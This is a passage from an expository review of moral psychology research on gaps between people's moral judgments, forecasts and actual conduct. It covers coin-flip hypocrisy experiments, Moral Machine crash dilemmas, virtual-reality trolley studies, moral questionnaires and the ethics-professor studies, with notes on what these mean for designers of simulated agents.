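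*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports an online version in which American participants divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. They could assign the tasks directly or flip their own coin. In the largest study, which was preregistered, 607 people chose as follows.

| Choice | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the short task openly | 321 | 53% |
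| Took the long task openly | 44 | 7% |
| Flipped a coin, then took the short task | 168 | 28% |
| Flipped a coin, then took the long task | 74 | 12% |

In the largest study, 242 people said they would flip the coin, and 69% of them took the short task. In an earlier study by the same team, 68% did. By the formula above, nearly two in five of those who lost the toss ignored it, about half the rate in Batson's study. A fair coin would have given the long task to 121 people in the largest study, but only 74 took it, so about 47 cheated. That is 8% of all participants, while more than half took the short task without any pretense of fairness.

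In another of these studies, Dong and colleagues found a much higher figure. They replaced the coin with a computer program that always assigned the long task, and 88% of those who chose to use it started the short task instead. This let the researchers see exactly who had cheated. But they warn that participants may have been unsure how the program made its choice, and people may feel less bound by an unexplained message on a screen than by a coin they tossed themselves.

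A separate finding, also called moral hypocrisy, has fared worse, though this has no bearing on the coin experiments. In 2007, Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that people forgive a wrong more readily when a member of their own group commits it. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024) describes two new experiments with about 600 people each, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed.

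Sie raises a different objection, that the students may never have endorsed a duty to offer an equal chance. Suppose someone kneels to help a stranger with spilled groceries and notices an expensive bracelet within reach. Offering the next helper who arrives an equal chance at it would be generous, but few people would think it a duty. The student who divides the tasks is similarly lucky, and a rating of 4.4 may mean only that she could have done better. The experimenters were the ones who suggested that fairness required an equal chance.

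This is a good defense of the students who openly took the better task. It is a weaker defense of those who chose the coin and ignored the result, because they had accepted the procedure and then pretended to follow it. Sie thinks that even they cared about morality, so much that they deceived themselves about their motives. Their ratings are consistent with this. When Batson's team secretly watched students with a labeled coin, those who cheated rated their choice at 5.56, which was higher than the 3.89 from those who openly took the better task but well short of full approval.

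People can therefore judge one act the best without condemning the others, and a survey that asks for "the most moral" option will make people's behavior look worse than one that asks what is permissible. A designer who wants to compare an agent with people's moral judgments must first choose between these questions.

The coin experiments also show that a final outcome can reveal little about a drive. In the largest study by Dong and colleagues, 81% of participants ended up with the short task, either by choosing it openly or after tossing a coin. A simulated agent that wanted only to save time, and took the long task by mistake one time in five, would produce about the same figure without flipping a coin. To reproduce the 40% who did flip, the agent would probably need something else, such as a drive to win approval. The designer would have to record both how the agent reached its decision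 and which task it took.

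## Traffic dilemmas: Moral Machine answers, car choices and driving simulators

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asks visitors to choose between two outcomes of a crash in which a self-driving car is bound to kill someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, or about 17 decisions per person. Far more people have answered these questions than have taken part in all the experiments with shocks, meals and coins.

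### From clicks to preferences

In one scenario, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and moves on to the next of the session's 13 scenarios.

Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One scenario in each session is completely random. The other 12 contrast the two groups on sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two scenarios for each. The program also randomly decides which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, for a total of nine features.

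To estimate how much each feature mattered, the researchers used conjoint analysis. For age, the calculation is

effect of age = share of young groups spared − share of old groups spared

The program assigns the other features at random, so they balance out over millions of scenarios. The effect of age was 0.49, which is the share of the time visitors spared the young minus the share of the time they spared the old. One of the two groups always survives, so these shares add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

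The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had only weak preferences for keeping the car on course and for saving pedestrians over passengers. Almost half a million of them also answered questions about their age, education, income, sex, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences, though some made preferences slightly stronger or weaker.

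Countries differed more. The researchers described each of 130 countries by its nine effects, and then grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other places with a Confucian tradition, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

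The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for saving people over pets and a strong preference for saving women. Visitors from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. This fits the meal experiment, in which more British than Chinese students gave up one meal to save five.

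Visitors chose whether to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries, and the smallest country in the analysis had only 101 respondents. Awad and colleagues argue that countries' answers cluster along known cultural boundaries, which random or careless clicking would not produce. This is good evidence that the answers are meaningful, but it does not show what they measure.

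### What a click measures

Visitors to the Moral Machine website answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Their answer is closest to a moral judgment. They aren't asked to forecast what they would do at the wheel, and their choice has no real stakes because they are neither riding in the car nor steering it and lose nothing either way. But the answer is a preference between two outcomes, and a visitor who thinks both are wrong still has to click on one.

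People might also judge a car differently from a driver. The best evidence on this comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked 376 Americans about a sacrifice that would kill the person in the car to save pedestrians. Participants rated it about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, though on average they favored neither requirement.

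### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

The same researchers ran five other online surveys that show a gap between what people approve of and what they would choose for themselves. In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it was more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian.

Another 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

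In a fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and finally by how likely they would be to buy such a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for comfort with others having it, but 33 for likelihood of buying it.

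Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone gains if others buy the self-sacrificing car, but each person is tempted to buy one that protects its passengers. A law could require self-sacrificing cars, but participants disliked the idea. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers worry that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by keeping people in more dangerous ordinary cars.

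This is a mismatch between people's verdicts and their forecasts of what they would buy. The surveys involved no actual purchases, and they cannot show how much the crash setting would matter to a buyer who was also thinking about price and comfort, or whether the buyer would ask about it at all. The earlier studies of charity and voting suggest that people overestimate their own generosity, so real buyers might be even less willing to choose the self-sacrificing car.

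### Letting people choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore a person's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should kill, and the others could also choose to "treat the lives" of both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

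These results are compatible. Someone with only a slight preference for saving women will still save the woman every time when forced to choose between two people who differ only in sex. A forced choice shows the direction of a preference, but the percentage may be a poor measure of its strength. Sex had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, where it competed with other features. A simulated agent with a tiny bias could also reach 87.7% in the forced version, so a designer would need to test it with and without competing features.

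In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected that the first two options specified whom the car should kill, while the third referred only to equal treatment. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, according to the reply. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the samples, since the second study used a convenience sample and the first a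 more representative one.

The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 decisions. Each slider covered one feature, for example saving the young or saving the old, and visitors could leave it in the middle to express a preference for equality. Among 585,531 visitors, the most common position was the middle for sex, fitness, pedestrians and inaction, but not for saving people, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. Social status was the one clear reversal, because visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the scenarios but most often set the slider to equality.

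However, each slider started at a position the program had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who wanted equality usually had to move it. The pattern was the same among visitors who moved a given slider, but they had also started from that estimate and had just made 13 forced choices. The preferences for saving more lives and for saving people over pets look secure. Whether the public wants cars to favor children depends on how the question is asked, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality when it was offered.

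### Trolleys in virtual reality

A headset or three-dimensional display can put people inside a dilemma instead of showing it to them from above. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 26 papers that report such experiments. Most of the papers that compared virtual reality (VR) with written dilemmas found more consequentialist choices in VR.

In 2012, Navarrete and colleagues put 293 people beside a virtual trolley track. Some could save five people by pulling a lever that sent the trolley toward one person instead, and 90.5% did so. For the others, the trolley was already heading for the one person, and 88.5% let it continue. These figures were similar to those from large surveys, so the virtual setting seemed to make little difference to people's choices.

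Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people dilemmas in both text and virtual reality (VR). On average, they chose the consequentialist option in 76% of the written dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones. The gap was larger for people who read the dilemmas first. Those who began in VR tended to stick to their choices when they saw the text, so a wish to be consistent may have hidden part of the difference.

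The largest gaps come from the footbridge case. In the first experiment in *Virtual Morality*, 20 participants wore a headset and stood behind a large man on a bridge. A voice told them they could push him to derail the train, and they had ten seconds to do it with a joystick. Fourteen (70%) did. Of 20 others who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a repeat with 60 people from the general public, 63% pushed, compared with 10% who approved on paper.

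Later experiments by the same Plymouth group (Francis, 2017; Terbeck, 2021) and by Maćkiewicz's team (2023) found gaps in the same direction. *Would you do it?* (Niforatos, Palma and colleagues, 2020) also found one for the ordinary trolley case.

| Experiment | Dilemma | People | Consequentialist on paper | Consequentialist in VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil, 2014 | Trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
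| Niforatos, 2020 | Trolley | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| *Virtual Morality*, first experiment | Footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| *Virtual Morality*, second experiment | Footbridge | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| Francis, 2017 | Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Terbeck, 2021 | Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Maćkiewicz, 2023 (pushing) | Footbridge | 82 | 18% | 53% |

The direction of the gap is consistent, but its size in the footbridge dilemma ranges from 12 to 53 points, and the experiments are small. With 20 people in each group, the 50-point gap in the first *Virtual Morality* experiment has a margin of error of about 27 points.

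A popular explanation is that people in VR see and hear the five victims, which makes the harm of doing nothing more vivid. Maćkiewicz's team tested this by making that harm more conspicuous, and choices did not change significantly, though only 36 people took part. The procedure may also have encouraged pushing. Participants in *Virtual Morality* had just practiced pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone, and then a voice suggested pushing the man. The researchers found that answering with a joystick did not make people more willing to approve of harm in written dilemmas, but they did not test whether the practice or the voice affected choices.

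Emotional arousal does not consistently predict people's choices. Heart rates rose by about 5 beats a minute in participants who faced the virtual footbridge dilemma and hardly changed in those who read it, but the rise did not predict who pushed. Navarrete's team found that more aroused participants made fewer consequentialist choices, while Patil's team found that they made more.

### Behind a virtual wheel

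Driving experiments find much smaller differences between formats. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, asked participants which of two obstacles in the road they would spare. In their first study, 85 people saw the choices both as text and as a realistic road scene. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, and the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In all conditions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, the elderly in about 10%, and women and girls in about 60%.

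The researchers conclude that the methods measure "very similar constructs". This is reasonable for the large effects, but the estimates of how the headset changed the weight given to age were too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. The task also involved less moral conflict than the footbridge dilemma. Drivers usually had to hit somebody, so they chose between victims and seldom had to decide whether to cause harm at all.

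In a second study, 93 people had either about four seconds or only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to decide, and the shorter limit weakened their preference for sparing the young over the old. Those with less time may have been unable to compare the victims, or they may just have pressed the wrong button or mistaken an adult for an elderly person.

A simple model shows why this matters. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, found that a single value for each kind of obstacle could describe drivers' choices well. In a common version of such a model, a driver choosing between obstacles with values *A* and *B* will

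spare the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*B* − *A*))

If a driver values a child's life 3 units more than an elderly person's, the driver spares the child 95% of the time. If haste causes a quarter of the choices to be made at random, with even odds, the rate falls to 84%, even though the driver's values have not changed. A designer who fitted an agent to the hurried choices would wrongly conclude that people care less about children when they have to act fast.

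What drivers do in real emergencies may reflect error more than preference. In a 2020 driving simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could hit either one pedestrian or five, only 43% hit the one. When the alternative to hitting five was an empty lane, 62.5% avoided the five. No plausible moral principle favors hitting five people over steering into an empty lane, so the rest probably failed to notice the lane or to steer in time. Eye tracking supports this explanation, because drivers glanced to the sides less often in the critical moments.

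Given more time, virtual drivers will often sacrifice themselves to save others. The 189 people tested by Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) generally saved the greater number, and many were willing to die if this would save at least five others. Bergmann and colleagues (2018), also with 189 participants, found that about 70% sacrificed themselves for five to seven pedestrians. Yet the people in the purchase surveys did not want a car that would sacrifice them. Part of the reason for this difference is probably that a virtual death has no real consequences for the driver.

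### Why a simulator has no real stakes

Whether a choice has real stakes depends on what the chooser believes. The students in the mouse experiment partly believed that the shocks were real, but people in a VR headset are certain that nobody will die, even when their hearts race. Navarrete and colleagues acknowledged that acts in VR lack the legal, reputational and physical consequences of real ones, and called their method an "intermediate step".

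Simulation is a useful intermediate step only if it brings choices closer to real conduct, and the real-stakes experiments do not show that it does. People shocked the one mouse more often than they had forecast, which matches the direction of the shift in VR, but fewer took a meal from one child to save five. In the Pain versus Gain task, a detailed imagined version closely matched the real one, which gives some reason to trust vivid simulations. Researchers cannot check whether this holds for trolley dilemmas, because a real test would involve killing people.

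Many of the simulations were also unconvincing. As Pucci and Gagliardi recount, the philosopher Erick Ramirez objected that Patil's participants saw the rail yard from a god's-eye view and went through eight dilemmas in quick succession, and that the figures on Navarrete's track did not behave like people. Better graphics would help only up to a point. Ramirez and a colleague argue that it is wrong to put someone through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. On that principle, researchers could never ethically run a footbridge simulation that people fully believed.

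Pucci and Gagliardi's review covers work up to 2025, including an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 36% of choices were consequentialist in VR and 18% on paper. None of the 26 papers it reviews compares virtual choices with records of real crashes. Such a comparison would be difficult because a crash report can show whom a car hit even if the driver never saw an alternative. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have realized that they did.

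The Moral Machine answers also don't show how people will feel once self-driving cars face such cases. In a passage missing from the journal version of their paper, Awad and colleagues warned that preferences might change when the cars start making these decisions and the victims are named people. They offered their data as a baseline for measuring any change.

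## Questionnaires about values and character

Few people will ever face the crashes in the Moral Machine. To measure someone's everyday morality, psychologists usually use a questionnaire. Respondents sum up their own values, feelings or habits, rather than judging one described situation as they would in a dilemma. Each person decides which situations to think of when answering.

Some questionnaires measure attitudes, which are favorable or unfavorable views of something, such as donating blood. Others measure traits, which are lasting tendencies to feel or act in a certain way. For example, the students in the mouse experiment rated how well the sentence "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" described them. Bostyn et al. also measured moral identity, which is how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self. Students read nine words such as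 "generous" and "honest", pictured someone with those qualities, and rated how good it would feel to be that person.

Tests of moral reasoning use dilemmas but grade people's reasons instead of their verdicts. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, for example, asked people whether a man should steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. Someone who worries only about prison is at an early stage of moral reasoning, and someone who appeals to the value of human life is at a later one. Two people can therefore reach the same stage while giving opposite answers.

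### Early doubts

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to each place to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that answered, more than 90% said no.

LaPiere's 1934 article became the standard example of people not doing what they say. But the letter he sent to hotels and restaurants asked for a forecast, not a moral judgment, and the person who answered it may not have been the person who served the Chinese couple he traveled with. Being asked about Chinese guests in general is also very different from meeting a polite couple at the door with a white professor.

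In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed more than 40 studies of attitudes and actions and found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. Augusto Blasi's 1980 review of research on moral reasoning was more encouraging. Most of the 70 or so studies found that people at higher stages of reasoning behaved better. Blasi went on to argue that people act on their moral judgments when being moral is part of how they see themselves, an idea that inspired much of the research on moral identity.

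### Average correlations

In a 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies that measured attitudes first and behavior later, Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. That is higher than Wicker's review suggested, but most of these attitudes had little to do with morality.

In *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behavior across 111 studies. The correlation was about as strong for helping others as for avoiding wrongdoing. They concluded that moral identity predicts behavior no better than other psychological measures do. McConnell (2018) writes in *Harnessing the Power of Moral Identity to Improve Morality* that the effect of moral identity is about as large as that of moral emotions or moral reasoning.

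A 2006 meta-analysis of moral reasoning by Geert Jan Stams and colleagues found a higher figure. It pooled 50 studies comparing young offenders with non-offenders of the same age. The offenders scored 0.76 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36 if the groups are the same size. But comparing offenders with non-offenders exaggerates how well the test would rank ordinary people. Researchers also usually tested the offenders after their crimes, so the lower scores may not have preceded the crimes.

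The largest body of evidence on prosocial traits comes from economic games, in which players divide money or decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies covering 51 traits. The studies measured players' choices directly, not through self-reports. More than half of the results were unpublished, which reduces the risk that the average reflects only studies that found an effect.

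| Measure | Studies or samples | Behavior | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (Kraus) | 88 | Later behavior of many kinds | 0.38 |
| Stage of moral reasoning (Stams) | 50 | Being a young offender | about 0.36 |
| Moral identity (Hertz and Krettenauer) | 111 | Helping, ethical conduct, avoiding wrongdoing | 0.22 |
| Proneness to guilt (Thielmann and colleagues) | 24 | Choices in games | 0.22 |
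| Honesty-humility (Thielmann and colleagues) | 80 | Choices in games | 0.20 |
| Empathy (Thielmann and colleagues) | 48 | Choices in games | 0.12 |

Honesty-humility is a tendency to treat others fairly even when it would be easy to exploit them. The correlations from games include a correction for measurement error, which raises them by 0.01 to 0.03. One measure, social value orientation, did better, with a correlation of 0.26. Researchers assess it by asking how people would split imaginary sums with someone else. Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge that this test closely resembles the games it predicts.

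The averages also hide large differences between games. Honesty-humility correlated at 0.26 with how much people gave in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. It correlated at only 0.02 with whether players accepted an offer in the Ultimatum Game, where the responder cannot exploit anyone. Popov and Thielmann, in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, also conclude that whether a trait affects behavior depends on what the situation allows.

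Studies of moral identity that relied entirely on self-reports found stronger links between identity and behavior than other studies did. People who want to look good may exaggerate both their values and their good deeds, which would make the two sets of answers agree even if their conduct did not match them. If this wish accounted for a quarter of the variation in each set, the two would correlate at 0.25 with no real connection between values and behavior. To find out how much self-reports inflate the link, researchers need to record what the same people actually do.

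### Ethics professors

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, collected such records for some kinds of conduct. They sent a survey to 980 professors in five US states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. The professors rated acts from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and then answered questions about their own behavior. The researchers also had voting records and the membership list of the main philosophical society, and over almost a year they sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

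| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating the meat of mammals bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Called giving 10% of income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income that donors said they gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Called it bad not to be a registered organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
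| Said they were registered donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Called not consistently answering student emails bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists held stricter views on several issues but did not behave significantly better on any of them. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust report the same overall finding from their other research, on topics such as courtesy at conferences and missing library books.

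Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but not much less likely to have eaten it the evening before (37% compared with 45%). A modest link between individuals' views and conduct is enough to explain this. Across the three groups, 27% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it the evening before, compared with 47% of the others, a difference of 20 points. The share who called it bad was 41 points higher among ethicists than among professors outside philosophy, so we should expect the share who had eaten it to be only 0.41 × 20, or about 8 points, lower, which matches the actual difference.

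The email results show how much self-reports can mislead. Professors who thought it worse to leave student emails unanswered also claimed to answer more of them (a correlation of 0.26). But those who called it bad replied to 63% of the test emails and the others to 61%, a difference well within chance. Professors' claimed reply rates correlated only weakly with their actual ones (0.14). Among the 122 who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test emails, only 31% replied to all three. Together, these 122 replied to about 65% of the test emails, hardly more than average.

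Some professors later said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognized, so a few may have answered truthfully about their own students while ignoring strangers.

Professors' reports of their own voting were mostly accurate. According to state records, ethicists who rated voting more highly voted more often (a correlation of 0.36), but the correlation for professors outside philosophy was 0.01. Averaged over all the issues, the correlation between ratings and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields. These figures are close to those from the moral identity research and the games, although much of the conduct was self-reported.

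### Traits that predict answers but not choices

The traits that correlated with students' answers to written dilemmas did not predict what the 192 students at the mouse cages did. Dickinson found something similar when people made choices that affected other people's bonuses. He measured "dark" traits, such as sadism and narcissism, and "light" traits, such as faith in humanity. In an earlier study, these traits had predicted the same people's answers to imaginary trolley dilemmas.

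Dickinson preregistered the hypothesis that people with darker traits would make more immoral choices about the bonuses, but the data did not support it. The one significant result was in the opposite direction, with people with darker traits less likely to let the larger loss happen. About 80% of the participants came from the quarters of the original group with the darkest and lightest traits, which should have made any effect of these traits easier to detect. Participants made few immoral choices, however, so the study could still have missed a weak effect.

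The research on games suggests that this failure is specific to certain traits. Thielmann and colleagues had enough data on 28 traits to compare games for real money with games for imaginary money. For 25 of them, including empathy and honesty-humility, the link with generosity did not differ significantly between the two. The exceptions were narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), which were more strongly linked to selfish choices when the money was imaginary. People who see themselves as ruthless may like to act that way when no real money is at stake, or real money may make everyone else more selfish too. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

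A designer could therefore use imaginary games to study how compassion or fairness varies between people, but would probably overestimate the effect of callousness.

### Matching the question to the act

In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered an explanation for the weak correlations in earlier research. Any behavior involves a particular action, target, context and time, and an attitude predicts it well only if the question measuring the attitude specifies the same things. "Do you care about honesty?" is a poor match for whether a diner returns 40 crowns next Friday. Kraus's meta-analysis supports this. In eight studies that varied only how well the question matched the behavior, the average correlation was 0.54 for matching questions and 0.13 for poorly matched ones.

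In the survey of professors, for example, respondents rated how good or bad it is to donate 10% of one's income to charity and said what percentage the typical professor should donate. Later they reported what percentage they had given in 2008.

Suppose Anna thinks giving 10% is admirable but 2% is enough, and she gives 2%. Ben thinks everyone should give 10%, and he gives 8%. Both rate giving 10% as "very morally good", so their answers to the first question cannot predict who gives more. On the second question, Anna writes 2 and Ben writes 10, which correctly predicts that Ben gives more.

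The real answers followed this pattern. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no correlation between the general rating and how much professors said they gave. Answers to the percentage question did correlate with reported giving, at 0.62 for professors outside philosophy, 0.46 for philosophers who were not ethicists, and 0.33 for ethicists, leaving out those who answered zero.

These correlations probably overstate how well the second question predicts conduct. Nobody checked the donations, and someone who knows she gave 2% may decide that 2% is the right amount. The question also doesn't exactly match the behavior, since it is about the typical professor. "What percentage will you give this year?" would match better, but the answer would be a forecast, not a moral judgment. A closer match improves prediction partly by moving the question from what people value to what they expect to do.

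Matching the question to the behavior doesn't guarantee a strong link either. The question about student emails named the action and the target, yet the answers did not predict replies. The newest large test, *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), used questionnaires that describe the behavior itself instead of feelings about it. Of the 5,806 people who filled them in across 22 studies, 1,843 also played games designed to elicit the same behavior.

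The scale for giving help correlated at 0.27 with sharing money in the Dictator Game. The scale for moral courage correlated at 0.24 with whether people confronted an authority figure who was acting unfairly. The scale for punishing others had correlations below 0.20 and did not predict who would pay to punish players who contributed too little to a shared fund.

Binder and colleagues had hoped for correlations above 0.30. Noise in the games may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers cite evidence that people's choices in such games correlate at about 0.6 when repeated after six weeks and 0.36 after four months. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, correcting for noise in both the games and the questionnaire would raise the correlation from 0.27 to between 0.38 and 0.49.

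The questionnaires also correlated more strongly with one another than with the games. After allowing for measurement error, the scales for giving help and for moral courage correlated at 0.60, although they measure different kinds of behavior. This may be because generous people are also brave, or because people who think well of themselves rate themselves highly on every scale. In the games, sharing money and confronting the authority figure were only weakly related. A designer who builds one general altruism drive to reproduce the questionnaire answers would therefore risk making agents more consistent across situations than people are.

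## Why statements and conduct differ

People's statements can overstate or understate what they will do. More students shocked the single mouse than had said they would, but fewer people switched the children's meals. People kept more money at a stranger's expense than those who read a description of the task expected to keep, yet people cheated less on a test than forecasters predicted. Psychologists and philosophers offer at least six explanations for such mismatches. An explanation that allows error in only one direction can't account for some of these results, while one that allows both needs a way to predict which will occur.

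### Calm forecasts of heated moments

The economist George Loewenstein proposed that people in a calm ("cold") state misjudge how an aroused ("hot") state, such as fear, hunger or embarrassment, will change what they want and do. He called this the hot-cold empathy gap. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) attributes this gap to four effects of emotion. Emotion directs attention, makes events feel closer, changes how people interpret what they see, and pushes them toward particular acts, such as escape when they are afraid. People have little insight into these effects, so a calm person imagining a tense situation predicts what they would do if they stayed calm.

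In one experiment, Van Boven and colleagues offered some people $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of an audience and asked others to imagine the offer. Of those who imagined it, 31% said they would dance, but only 8% of those who faced it agreed. The lowest price people would accept averaged $21 in the imagined version and $53 in the real one. The researchers add that fear of embarrassment also keeps bystanders from helping in emergencies and makes people obey authority.

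Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, explain why the error can go either way. They asked 27 people how much they would pay, from $0 to $4, to avoid eating each of 50 mostly unpleasant foods, such as pigs' feet. In the first round the participants imagined that they might have to eat one, and in the second they knew they might. A calm person may underestimate both the disgust and the pain of parting with money, and these two mistakes have opposite effects:

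imagined bid − real bid ≈ (amount added by underestimating the pain of paying) − (amount lost by underestimating the disgust)

Imagined bids averaged $1.63 and real bids $1.92, so people seem to have underestimated the disgust more. Everyone made the imagined bids first, which may have affected the result, although people usually try to be consistent when they judge the same thing twice.

A simulated agent whose compassion grows with arousal, as in the circuit Byrnes proposes, could also mispredict its own conduct. Suppose a calm agent gives a weight of 2 to eating a meal and 1 to the discomfort of leaving a friend hungry. It predicts that it will keep the meal, but when it meets the friend, arousal triples the weight of the discomfort to 3 and it gives the meal away. Another calm agent gives a weight of 1 to the meal and 2 to the discomfort, so it predicts that it will give the meal away.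 If hunger then raises the weight of the meal to 3, it keeps the meal.

The best evidence that feelings cause errors in moral forecasts comes from research on cheating. Teper first found that students with stronger bodily arousal cheated less, or forecast less cheating (a correlation of −0.59 for the sweating measure). In *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts* (2015), Teper, Tullett and colleagues then manipulated what forecasters believed about their arousal. Forecasters given false signals of high arousal made predictions closer to how students actually behaved. Those who attributed their arousal to something unrelated predicted more cheating.

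Teper acknowledges that in other situations emotion may undermine moral behavior. Unless we can predict which feelings people will misjudge, the empathy gap can explain any result after the fact. Colman and colleagues suggest the gap could explain both the mouse and the money findings, and cite Kang and Camerer as evidence that people overestimate how bad a feeling will be. But Kang and Camerer found that people underestimated their disgust. If people also underestimated their distress at a stranger's pain, they would have spent more to prevent it than they forecast, but they spent less.

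Other research does find overestimation. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* describes the "impact bias", people's tendency to expect their feelings to be stronger and last longer than they do. This is compatible with an empathy gap, because someone can overestimate how miserable guilt will make them and still underestimate how much it will affect their choice. The bias may depend on age. In *Divergent directions of bias*, younger adults overestimated their future emotions and older adults underestimated them. Many participants in moral experiments are students, so on this evidence they should expect to feel worse about doing harm than they actually do. That would fit the findings about mice and money, but not those about meals and cheating.

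### Thin descriptions

A written scenario leaves out most of what a person would see, hear and feel in the real situation. Readers imagine the rest, and a familiar rule such as "don't hurt people" easily decides their answer because the description makes little else vivid. In the real situation, money, time pressure and other people also influence the choice. On this account, predictions of behavior err toward whatever rule the description brings to mind.

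The Pain versus Gain task supports this, since people who imagined it in full detail kept about as much money as those who did it for real. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) tested the effect of a description more directly by giving 334 French psychology students three dilemmas in which they would have to kill one person by hand to save five. Some students read a short story describing each situation, and others saw only the questions. The story made students more willing to say they would kill the one, partly because it made the act seem more plausible, but it did not change how appropriate they thought the act was.

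So extra detail can change forecasts without changing judgments, and here it changed forecasts in the same direction as the real cages did. It did not make the students more emotional, which suggests that detail can have an effect without arousal. But the experiment did not test what anyone would actually do, and the stories were only a few sentences long.

Cheating is harder to explain this way. Teper's forecasters saw every sum, while forecasters in a pilot study only said once how many times they would cheat. The gap between forecast and conduct was about the same size in both (*d* = 0.98 and 0.96), so the extra detail seems to have made no difference. A description that brings a rule to mind should also make people predict more honesty than they show, but these forecasters predicted less.

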